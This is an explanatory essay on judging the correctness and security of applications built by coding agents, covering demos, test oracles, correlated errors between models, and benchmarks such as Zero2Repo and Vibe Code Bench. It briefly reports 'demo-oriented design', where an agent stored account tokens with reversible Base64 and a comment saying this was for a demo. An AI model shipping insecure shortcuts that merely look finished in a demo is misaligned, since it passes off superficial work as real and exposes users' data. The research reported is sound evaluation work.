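# Evaluating the correctness and safety of applications built by autonomous agents

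## What is being judged, and why does a working demo prove so little?

A coding agent is an AI model that plans, writes, runs and revises software over many steps with little or no human help. Many people now have agents build whole applications from plain-language requests and never review the code, a practice called vibe coding. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) reports medians of 8,254 lines of code and 8.39 days of building per application. Agents at Anthropic have written a much larger program, a C compiler (a program that translates C into machine instructions) of about 100,000 lines. Evaluating such software means predicting how it will behave in use from a limited number of observations made beforehand. The easiest observation is a demo, in which someone opens the application, clicks through it and sees that it works.

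### The agent and what it builds

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, files and instructions and runs it in a loop. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. With the harness's tools, the model can inspect and edit a project's files and run the commands that build and test the program (*ForgeTrain*, 2026). Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop in the company's harness into gathering context, acting and verifying the result. For example, when a user asks the model to fix failing tests, it runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and edits the relevant files, and runs the tests again.

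The loop depends on visible results such as error messages and failing tests, so it gives the agent no signal about a missing permission check that causes no error. The harness can also keep only so much of a session in the model's view. When that space fills up, Claude Code condenses the conversation into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. A rule the owner typed at the start may be gone by the time the model writes the last few pages, unless the owner also put it in the file that the harness loads at the start of every session.

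Most of these applications run on the web and have several parts. The interface is what appears in the user's browser. The server is a program on another machine that receives requests from the interface, applies the application's rules and sends back answers, with a separate address for each kind of request. A database holds the records. Configuration consists of the settings and secret keys that determine, for example, who can reach the database. Outside services, run by other companies, handle things like card payments and email. A demo shows only the interface, which protects very little because anyone with modest skill can send a request straight to the server. Deng and colleagues audited 200 live applications and found that just over half of the security faults were in server code.

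A specification states what the software must do, in prose, code or logic. A test runs some part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Code coverage measures how much of the program the tests run. NIST, the US standards institute, describes statement coverage as the proportion of statements that are run, and branch coverage as the proportion of branches (the alternative routes at each decision in the code). A line can run during a test and still be wrong, and coverage does not show when a check is missing.

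A vulnerability is a fault that lets someone do what the application should not allow. NIST's glossary entry on *vulnerability* lists more than a dozen official definitions, and several include weaknesses that a person might trigger by accident.

### A clinic that takes bookings

Take an invented clinic whose manager asks an agent for a booking application. Patients log in, choose a clinician and a time, pay, and can later move or cancel the appointment. The manager gives four rules:

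1. No clinician has two appointments at the same time.
2. Back-to-back appointments are fine: one may start at the moment another ends.
3. Patients see only their own records.
4. A patient who cancels at least 24 hours ahead gets a refund.

Does the application do what these rules require? Engineers call the work of answering that question verification, and it takes the specification as given.

Engineers use the term validation for the separate question of whether the rules were what the clinic wanted. NASA's software handbook calls for checking whether the requirements will meet the needs of customers and users in both normal and abnormal conditions, and whether they introduce unintended features. The clinic's third rule has a problem of this sort because, read literally, it stops a parent from seeing a small child's appointments. An application that obeyed the rule would pass every test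 derived from it and still frustrate many families.

An application must also withstand attack. Ordinary tests mostly confirm that permitted actions succeed, whereas an attacker tries forbidden ones, in any order and through any address on the server, and needs only one to work. The manager wrote a rule about records but nothing about how to store passwords or handle a request containing malicious code, so an application can meet the whole specification and still be vulnerable.

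The last question is what harm follows when the application fails, which cannot be determined from the code alone. The same double-booking fault might delay a patient's diagnosis at a clinic but only require an apology at a hairdresser's. Exposed records show this more plainly. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found about 5,000 publicly reachable items, built with popular AI coding tools, that held sensitive corporate data. One was a hospital application with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Axios checked several of the exposed applications itself, but did not list the hospital's among those it verified. Replit and Base44, two of the platforms, replied that a public application is not in itself a sign of a breach, since owners can choose to publish. That answer is reasonable for the holiday plans that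 the search also found, but not for patient records. The researchers said that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting, so an application could do the same harm even if all its code were correct.

### Five faults

Suppose the agent delivers the clinic's application with these faults in it:

- (a) It refuses back-to-back appointments. Two appointments overlap when each starts before the other ends: s₁ < e₂ and s₂ < e₁, where s is a start time and e an end time. The agent wrote ≤ where it needed <, so a booking at 10:30 clashes with one that finishes at 10:30.
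- (b) Rescheduling skips the overlap check. The agent put the check in the code that creates an appointment. The code that moves an existing appointment writes the new time straight to the database.
- (c) Two simultaneous requests can take the same slot. The server first looks up whether the slot is free and then saves the booking. If a second request arrives between the lookup and the save, the server finds the slot free both times and saves both bookings.
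- (d) One older address on the server lacks the ownership check. The current page confirms that a record belongs to the person who has logged in. An address left over from an earlier version returns any record whose number appears in the request.
- (e) The agent misread the refund rule. It took "at least 24 hours ahead" to mean "by the day before". A patient who cancels a 09:00 Tuesday appointment at 18:00 on Monday gets the money back on 15 hours' notice.

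None of these faults is unusual. Deng and colleagues found one much like the ownership fault in a real application, where the agent had added a check for a valid access key to a new group of addresses but left eleven older addresses open.

### Why the demo succeeds anyway

The manager logs in as a test patient and books Tuesday at 10:00, and the appointment appears. She tries to book the same slot again, and the application correctly refuses. She moves the appointment to an empty Thursday afternoon and opens the patient's record. She cancels one appointment a week ahead and sees a refund, then cancels another an hour before it starts and sees none. This demo is more careful than most applications get, but it reveals none of the five faults.

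She never booked a slot right next to another one, and she moved her appointment to a time when nothing could clash. She was the only user, so no second request arrived at the wrong moment. The interface no longer uses the old address, so she could not have reached it by clicking. Her two cancellations fell on either side of the refund boundary, but too far from it to reveal the error. For a 09:00 appointment, the correct rule and the agent's version give different results only for cancellations between 09:01 and 23:59 on the day before. That is 899 of the 525,600 minutes in a year, so a cancellation at a random minute in the year before the appointment would have had about a 1 in 585 chance of exposing the error.

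An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. This demo would succeed whether the application was flawless or had the five faults, so it does nothing to tell the two apart. It does rule out an application that crashes on opening or loses the booking. But by then the agent has usually repeated its loop many times, correcting whatever visibly failed, and has already removed the failures that a demo easily reveals.

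Designing an application to demo well can sometimes introduce the fault, a pattern Deng and colleagues call demo-oriented design. In one of their cases, the application stored secret tokens for accessing a user's account in the browser, "encrypted" with Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. A comment in the code said the method was for a demo. The screen would have looked the same with proper encryption. They also found that the most common source of vulnerabilities was safety requirements that the user had never stated. Such requirements often have no effect on visible behaviour.

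Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, collected 132 accounts of how people checked their agent's work from 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources. Skipping the checks was the most common practice, at 36%, and people who skipped them often took the fact that the code ran without errors as a sign of quality. Another 29% described testing or editing by hand. These proportions are rough because people who write about their coding habits online are self-selected. For *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), the same researchers surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who reported never checking were non-developers. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, but the less experienced people lacked the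 means to improve it.

Automated tests are becoming more common in vibe-coded projects. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) found test files in 52.8% of 335 public projects whose creators described them as vibe-coded, compared with 57.0% of similar projects without the label and around 90% of popular projects. Among the vibe-coded projects begun in October or November 2026, the figure was 72.2%. The paper did not assess the quality of the tests, and it suggests that many may simply be a by-product of how agents now work. If so, the tests may repeat the agent's mistakes. With the refund fault, an agent that takes the rule to be "by the day before" will probably write a test that expects a refund at 18:00 on Monday, and the test will pass.

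### How much a few paths leave out

Features that work separately can fail together, for example when a patient reschedules into a slot that another patient already has. The number of possible interactions grows quickly, because there are n! / (t!(n − t)!) ways to choose t features from n. An application with 30 features has 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 27,405 groups of four. If each feature is either on or off, every pair has four possible settings and every triple has eight, so there are 1,740 settings to try for pairs and 32,480 for triples. All 30 features together have over a billion on-off combinations.

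The task is less hopeless than these figures suggest. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 in which the institute's researchers found that one or two conditions triggered most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. A two-condition failure might appear only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. NIST has not seen a failure that needed more than six conditions. Each run also tests many combinations at once. With 30 on-off features, it tests one of the four possible settings for each of the 435 pairs. A well-chosen set of runs can therefore cover all the settings of every pair, or of every group of four, with far fewer tests than the raw counts suggest, because the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

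A demo gets little of this benefit, because someone who wants the application to work tends to choose the same sort of patient, an empty calendar and a sensible time of day on every run. The clinic's faults fit NIST's pattern well, since each requires two conditions. The overlap error requires an existing appointment and a new one that touches it, the rescheduling fault requires a move and an occupied slot, and the ownership fault requires the old address and somebody else's record number. A systematic search over pairs is good at finding such faults, provided that whoever sets it up includes the old address and the occupied slot among the things to vary. Timing faults are harder to find this way, because a tester can't make two requests arrive a few milliseconds apart by changing a setting in a form.

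The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he knew of exceptions, since one can try every possible input when the number of inputs is finite. The refund rule comes close to this. A patient might cancel a fixed appointment at any of the 525,600 minutes in the preceding year, and a computer can test them all in moments. But each test needs an expected answer to compare with the result, and if the agent that misread the rule also supplies those answers, all 525,600 tests pass.

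## How can anyone tell whether an output is right?

In software engineering, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is right, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 694 publications on the problem and described it as a bottleneck for automated testing in general. A tool can produce a million cancellation times for the clinic in moments, but it cannot work out from the times alone which patients should get refunds.

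In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if checking its output is possible in theory but too hard in practice. The clearest example is a program that people write because they don't know the answer. Suppose the clinic's manager asks for a feature that arranges forty clinicians' rotas so that patients wait as little as possible. Anyone can check a rota for double bookings, but checking that no better rota exists is much harder, because the manager doesn't already have the best one to compare it with.

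Barr and colleagues define an oracle D as a function that takes a record of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true (acceptable) or false, though it may give no verdict on some records. They compare it with an imaginary oracle G that always gives the right verdict. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a) for every record a) and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). An unsound oracle can produce what *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a miss, where the tester believes a faulty program has passed. An incomplete oracle can produce a false alarm, and most real oracles are prone to both errors.

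### Where the expected answer can come from

The obvious way to tell whether an output is right is to check it against a written specification. The clinic's fourth rule, for example, is to give a refund exactly when s − c ≥ 24 hours, where s is the appointment's start and c is the time of cancellation. A tester can compare the application's decisions with this rule for every minute of the year. The rule doesn't cover situations the manager never considered, such as a clinician cancelling, and people can dispute its results even where it does apply. On the weekend when the clocks go forward, 09:00 on Saturday is only 23 hours before 09:00 on Sunday, so a patient who thinks she has cancelled a full day ahead gets no refund. Specifications also go out of date quickly, as Barr and colleagues point out, and formal ones, written in logic, can contain errors.

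A second program can supply the answers instead. If the clinic is replacing an older booking system, a tester can send both systems the same requests and investigate every difference. This is called differential testing, and Barr and colleagues call the second program a pseudo-oracle. For Anthropic's agent-built C compiler, the established compiler GCC can serve as the second program. The tester misses any fault that both programs share, because it produces no difference. Harmless differences cause false alarms, for instance when one system lists appointments by clinician and the other by time.

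Often the second program is an earlier version of the first. In regression testing, developers rerun their old tests after each change and look into any result that differs. This helps keep working features from breaking, but if the clinic's first version skipped the overlap check when patients rescheduled, the comparison will count double bookings as correct. The old version also becomes unreliable when the requirements change. If the manager extends the notice period from 24 to 48 hours, the old version will be wrong only for cancellations made between 24 and 48 hours before the appointment.

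A metamorphic relation is a known link between a program's outputs for related inputs. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes eˣ. Because eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1, the outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, and a tester can check this without knowing either value. The check can miss errors, since a program that computed 2ˣ by mistake would satisfy the relation for every a. Relations need not involve arithmetic. For example, a search for pages that match either of two queries should find at least as many pages as a search for one of them.

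The refund rule has a useful relation of this sort. Moving the appointment and the cancellation later by the same amount should not change the decision, because the notice stays the same. The agent's day-before rule breaks this relation. It allows a refund when a 09:00 Tuesday appointment is cancelled at 18:00 on Monday. If both times move seven hours later, to 16:00 and 01:00 on Tuesday, the application refuses the refund, although the notice is still 15 hours. This exposes the fault without the tester having to state the right answer. But someone has to think of the relation, and Barr and colleagues call automating that step the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing. An agent that treats refunds as depending on the calendar date has no reason to expect this relation to hold. It might well propose a different one, that cancelling earlier never loses a refund, but the wrong rule satisfies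 that relation, so testing it would not expose the fault.

Crashes, freezes and memory leaks are wrong in almost any program. Barr and colleagues call a check for such obvious failures an implicit oracle. It requires no knowledge of what the application is for, so it suits tools that run unattended. It would miss all five of the clinic's faults, because none of them causes a crash.

The last resort is to ask a person. A receptionist knows things that nobody wrote down, such as that a parent may see a small child's appointments. But her time is expensive, and people make mistakes when they judge results in bulk. Barr and colleagues cite a study that used Daikon, a tool that runs a program many times and lists rules that always seemed to hold. Some of those rules are false, and a person has to remove them. People in the study misclassified half of the false rules.

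### One misreading in two places

Coding agents make the problem worse because the same model often writes both the program and its tests. Having misread the refund rule, the clinic's agent might write these three tests for an appointment at 09:00 on Tuesday:

| Cancelled | Notice | Clinic's rule | Agent's code | Agent's test expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | 24 h | refund | refund | refund |
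| Monday 23:59 | 9 h 1 min | no refund | refund | refund |
| Tuesday 00:00 | 9 h | no refund | no refund | no refund |

All three tests pass. They are good tests by ordinary standards, since two of them fall on either side of a boundary, where programmers often make mistakes. But that boundary comes from the wrong rule.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how much a model's own faulty code weakens its tests. Five models wrote programs for tasks from three public collections, and the study kept, for each task, the faulty program whose fault was hardest to notice. Tests that the model wrote independently of the code detected 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests it wrote after the faulty code. Prompting the model to reason step by step made no difference. Because the study selected hard faults, neither percentage applies to agents'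 mistakes in general, but the comparison between them is fair. The results also suggest that hiding the code is only a partial remedy, because the independent tests still missed three quarters of the faults.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) call a test misguided if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. They give an example from a real Java project, in which a function was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same characters, even if they were stored in different types of object. The faulty version returned "not equal" for two copies of "abc" stored in different ways, and a model that saw this code wrote a test requiring "not equal". They tried 11 models on 318 functions from real projects. Showing a model the faulty code produced more misguided tests, and fewer tests that found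 the bug, than showing it the corrected code.

The remedy is to have the model describe in prose what the function is meant to do, then write tests from that description without the code in its prompt. Adding the description but leaving the code in the prompt was not enough. The remedy works best when the surrounding code and the function's name make the intention clear, as they do for a function called "equals". The clinic's agent misread the manager's rule before it wrote the code, so a description based on that code would probably repeat "by the day before". Writing tests directly from the manager's rule would give the model another chance to read it, though it may make the same mistake again.

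### Would a second author make different mistakes?

Perhaps somebody else should write the tests, or a second version of the program. Engineers had already applied this idea in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Predictions of its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

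Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked separately in the same programming language. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, different for every student so that a common test set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a heavily tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

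If each of 27 versions fails independently, version i with probability pᵢ, the probability that none fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is calculated similarly, and the probability that at least two fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of inputs on which at least two versions fail at 127 in the million. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected under independence, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

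About half the faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes random slips but leaves common misconceptions.

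Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's originators, and three of his former students objected to the result. They said that the programs were small, the development process was casual, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had published no test of independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had tested it and also rejected it. Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, although they conceded that all the experiments, including theirs, relied on students.

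They never claimed that extra versions were useless. In their data, the average program failed on 0.0007 of inputs and the majority vote of the average group of three failed on 0.00004, so voting cut failures about 17-fold. If three programs with that failure rate had failed independently, the majority would have failed on roughly 3 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.0000015 of inputs, an improvement of several hundredfold. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that lives depend on, where the target may be one failure in a billion hours.

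### Do different models make different mistakes?

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same missile specification to coding agents, using 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. The others tended to fail on the same inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

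Most of the affected programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has radius 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. Changing the programming language often did not change which inputs caused failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

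Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend voting. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three, voting reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 11,844 groups had none. But 10,296 of those groups contained at least two of the 27 perfect programs, which guaranteed a correct majority. Only the other 1,548 succeeded because their programs failed at different times.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 contest problems and twelve models to test whether programs fail independently. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they should share about F₁F₂/T failures by chance. Two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests, for example, should share about 1.2. The overlap was significantly larger than expected by chance for 65.9% of pairs, and for 71.8%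 on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Some of this may only reflect differences in how hard the tests are. A vote among five programs delivered 44% of the improvement that independence would have given, and 24% when all five came from the same model. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

The evidence conflicts on whether models' errors will overlap less as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions, found that accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong, as were models from the same developer. These findings differ partly in what they measure, since two programs can fail the same test with different outputs, and comparing those outputs still reveals a problem.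 Identical wrong answers are more serious when one model is used to check another, and they can be very common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

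So the clinic's manager would do better to get tests from another company's model than to ask the first one again, but she should not treat agreement between the two models as independent confirmation.

### Using disagreement as a warning

If two programs for the same task give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be right, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* to build a measure that needs no oracle. They have a model write the same program several times, run the results on many generated inputs, and count how often two randomly chosen programs disagree. Incoherence, I, is the probability of such a disagreement, and error, E, is the probability that one program's output is wrong.

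Let I be the probability that two of a model's programs disagree on an input, and E the average probability that a program is wrong. Two programs can disagree only if at least one is wrong, and the probability of that is at most E + E, so I ≤ 2E. If a model's programs disagree on 10% of inputs, then on average each is wrong on at least 5%. The argument assumes that each input has only one correct output. Two booking applications that list the same appointments in different orders would disagree without either being wrong.

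Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. Of the tasks where a model's programs made any errors, 66% on HumanEval and 69% on MBPP showed some incoherence. Ranking the models by how many tasks showed incoherence gave almost the same order as ranking them by how many showed errors against a reference solution, with rank correlations of 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP. Within a typical model, however, the correlation between incoherence and error from task to task was only 0.69 on HumanEval and 0.56 on MBPP, so incoherence is a much better guide to which model to use than to whether a particular program is right.

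Generating more programs per task detects more errors. With GPT-4o, two programs per task were enough to detect 33% to 40% of the tasks with errors, and fifty detected about 82%, at roughly 25 times the cost. A lack of incoherence is only weak evidence that the programs are correct. On MBPP, the average error was 30% over all tasks and still 19% over those with no incoherence.

The clinic's refund rule shows why shared errors go undetected. Suppose the model misreads the rule with probability q each time it writes the program, and makes no other mistakes. Let d be the share of inputs for which the correct reading and the misreading give different answers. Then the error is qd, and the incoherence is 2q(1 − q)d, because two programs can disagree only if one has the right rule and the other the wrong one. As q rises from a half to one, the error doubles while the incoherence falls to zero.

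If the model misreads the rule with probability q, the chance that ten programs include both readings is 1 − q¹⁰ − (1 − q)¹⁰. This is 99.8% when q is 0.5, 65% when q is 0.9, and less than 10% when q is 0.99. When both readings appear, a tester who finds an input on which they differ can ask the manager about that case, for example whether a patient who cancels at 18:00 on Monday should get a refund. If the model misreads the rule every time, all ten programs give the same answer for every minute of the year, so the tester finds no disagreement to ask her about.

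## How are whole applications scored, and how well do agents do?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with prepared checks, so people can compare agents on the same work. Its designers decide what counts as correct before the agent starts. If the agent misreads a task and writes tests that repeat the mistake, those tests don't affect its score.

Early coding benchmarks such as HumanEval tested single short functions. SWE-bench tests patches, which are small changes to existing programs. The agent receives a real problem report from an open-source project and edits the code, and the project's tests check the result. OpenAI released a checked version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) cites flawed tests and the leakage of tasks into models' training data. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*,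 Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that covers leakage and any hidden requirements in the tests.

Even a patch benchmark with perfect tests would be a poor guide to the clinic's application. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) points out that in an established project, other people have already decided how to handle time zones, duplicate records and errors. An agent that starts from an empty folder has to make all those decisions itself. Making them can separate models that have similar scores on patch benchmarks. MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.8 percentage points apart on SWE-bench, but 42.7 points apart on *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), where they had to build complete web applications.

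### Rebuilding a project from its requirements

In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild 17 open-source projects without access to the original code. For each project, language models studied the original and wrote a requirements document and an interface contract, and the agent decided everything these left open. The requirements document describes what the software must do, including in boundary cases and when errors occur. The interface contract fixes the names and arguments that other programs use to call the software, so that the same tests can run on any agent's version.

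One task is to build a parser for TOML, a format for settings files. Ordinary binary arithmetic can't represent 0.1 exactly, so the parser must let the caller supply a different way to store such numbers. A hidden test supplies an exact decimal type, parses 0.1, and checks that the result is exactly 0.1 and that whole numbers are unaffected.

The agent gets the two documents, an empty folder and two hours. It can write and run as many tests as it likes, but the hidden tests are not on its machine, and it can't reach the websites that host the original code. It submits its work by writing a small file. The evaluation software then copies the folder into a fresh, isolated environment with no network connection, adds the hidden tests and runs them. Software the agent installed outside the folder isn't copied, so a project that depends on it will fail. The agent solves the task only if every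 test passes, and it never sees the results.

Before releasing a task, Yang and colleagues checked its tests in two ways. A version adapted from the original project had to pass every test, while versions with deliberately inserted faults, empty projects and projects that used forbidden shortcuts all had to fail. These checks found flawed sets of tests, including one that accepted a program that broke a stated rule and another that never checked a rule about status codes. The first check guards against tests that reject correct programs, and the second against tests that accept faulty ones, though only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to insert.

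### What does 387 out of 388 mean?

Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness did best, solving 15 of the 17 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 in the OpenCode harness solved 14, and the two weakest combinations solved one each. No combination solved a task that involved writing navigation software in C.

Of the 306 attempts, 134 succeeded and 172 failed. In 51 of the failures, the tests produced no complete result, usually because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting anything. Most of the other 121 were close: 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, including 23 that passed at least 99%.

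Claude Opus 5.5 came closest on a tool that detects patterns in prose, where its program passed 387 of 388 tests. All-or-nothing scoring gives this attempt a zero, the same as an empty submission, while partial scoring gives it 99.7%, which suggests a finished product. A user can't tell from either score whether the remaining fault matters, and Yang and colleagues have not published a breakdown of individual failed tests.

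Suppose the clinic's application also fails one of 388 tests. It scores 99.7% whether the failed test concerns the wording of a confirmation email or rescheduling into an occupied slot, although the second failure means that it double-books clinicians. A partial score can also rank applications in the wrong order. An application that fails 50 tests because of a small mistake in how it displays dates scores 87%, well below the one that double-books clinicians.

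All-or-nothing scoring avoids that problem, but it is very sensitive to mistakes in the tests. If each of 388 tests had an independent 0.1% chance of rejecting correct software, a flawless program would pass them all only 68% of the time (0.999³⁸⁸ ≈ 0.68). Running the tests on a version of the original project catches many such mistakes. It doesn't catch tests for behavior that the original happens to have but the requirements don't specify, because the original passes those tests too.

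Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argues that pass-or-fail scoring is too coarse to compare the best agents. The scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the error in its tests. Hu recommends graded credit for tasks that produce a quantity, such as how much faster a program runs. This is sensible for speed, which has a natural scale, but the share of tests passed has none because it depends on how many tests someone wrote for each feature. Partial scores are still useful for seeing whether a weak agent is improving. For someone deciding whether to use an application, a complete pass is the better requirement, and any failed test is worth examining.

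### How much the harness and the choice of tasks matter

GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in the Codex harness but 12 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in OpenCode but 11 in Anthropic's own Claude Code. A result therefore needs to be identified by both model and harness. But each model and harness pair had only one attempt per task, so some of these gaps may be luck. With GPT-6 Astra, the two harnesses gave different outcomes on five tasks, and Codex did better on four of them. If the harnesses were equally good, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen 3 times in 8.

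The sample has only 17 tasks, nine of them in Python. The first 11 came from well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training. Yang and colleagues chose them to see whether agents could rebuild something familiar, and they expect lower scores on unfamiliar projects. Their published counts fit that expectation. Across all combinations, agents succeeded in 100 of 198 attempts on the first 11 tasks (51%) and in 34 of 108 on the six added later (31%). The later tasks may be harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

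Zero2Repo's requirements documents are also far more exact than anything a clinic manager is likely to write. A manager who described boundary cases as carefully would have stated what happens to a patient who cancels 15 hours ahead, leaving the agent little room to misread the refund rule. Zero2Repo therefore measures how well agents build from precise documents, while most vibe coders supply something much vaguer.

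### Scoring an application through the browser

Vibe Code Bench is closer to the clinic's situation. It has 100 descriptions of web applications, each under a page long and written in non-technical language. Some of the applications are for personal use, such as a habit tracker, and others are for new businesses or internal company use. Half of the descriptions are public, and the official scores come from the other 50.

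Vals AI, the company behind the benchmark, first considered ordinary automated tests. Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, explains that such tests depend on how the program is organised and what its addresses are, and a request that specified all this would no longer resemble a real user's. Zero2Repo accepts this loss of realism and adds an interface contract. Vals AI instead has a browser agent, an AI model that operates a web browser, use the finished application as a person would.

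The coding agent has up to five hours and can use a database, a test version of a payment service and a dummy email system. The evaluation software then tries to start the finished application, which scores zero if it won't start. Otherwise, the browser agent works through a set of workflows, each a sequence of substeps such as creating an account, publishing a post and checking that it appears. There are 964 workflows and 10,131 substeps in all. In the original scoring, a workflow passed if at least 90% of its substeps succeeded. An application's score is the percentage of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over the 50 applications.

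Tran and colleagues tested 16 models, and the best, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 61.8%. In an earlier summary for a conference, they reported a best score of 58%. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores on individual applications varied widely, and were most often close to either zero or 100%. Even among the top five models, only 8.8% of applications passed every workflow, and 12.8% passed none. Tasks were much harder when the application had to take payments and send emails. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 71% on applications that needed neither service and 30% on the seven that needed both. The clinic's application takes payments and would probably send emails too.

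Models that tested their own work more also scored higher. The correlation between a model's average number of browser actions per application and its score was 0.72, and adjusting for how long the model worked didn't change it. The number of edits had almost no correlation with the score (0.09). Telling an agent to test more might improve its applications, but the correlation doesn't establish this because it compares 16 different models, and a generally stronger model may both test more and write better code. Separating the two explanations would require varying the amount of testing within a single model.

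### How reliable is a browser agent as a grader?

To compare the automated grader with people, Tran and colleagues had three reviewers grade 1,401 substeps in 18 applications by hand, with two reviewers for each application. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 89% to 94% of the substeps they shared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the official grader at the time, agreed with the reviewers 86.4% of the time on average, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. GPT-5.2 agreed with them only 36.1% of the time in the same role, which is worse than random guessing.

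*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) used a different browser grader, which reached 99% agreement with human experts over 1,082 test steps. The two studies used different applications and test steps, so the gap between 86% and 99% doesn't come only from the graders. Together, they show that browser agents can be good graders, but that each one should be checked against people before anyone relies on it.

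Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Krishnan reports that the browser agent was often more persistent than human testers and found features they had missed. Persistence helps a grader establish whether a feature exists, but it may also lead the grader to pass a feature that most users would never find.

Small grading errors add up over a workflow. Suppose a workflow has ten substeps, and a grader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each one that works. A flawless workflow would pass only 60% of the time if every substep had to succeed, but 91% of the time if one failure were allowed. Vals AI chose its 90% threshold after seeing how often human testers agreed with each other.

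The drawback of this tolerance is that it applies to any failed substep, however important. For example, a ten-step workflow for the clinic might log in, book an appointment and, in the last step, try to move it into an occupied slot. If the application allowed the double booking, only the last step would fail, and the workflow would still pass.

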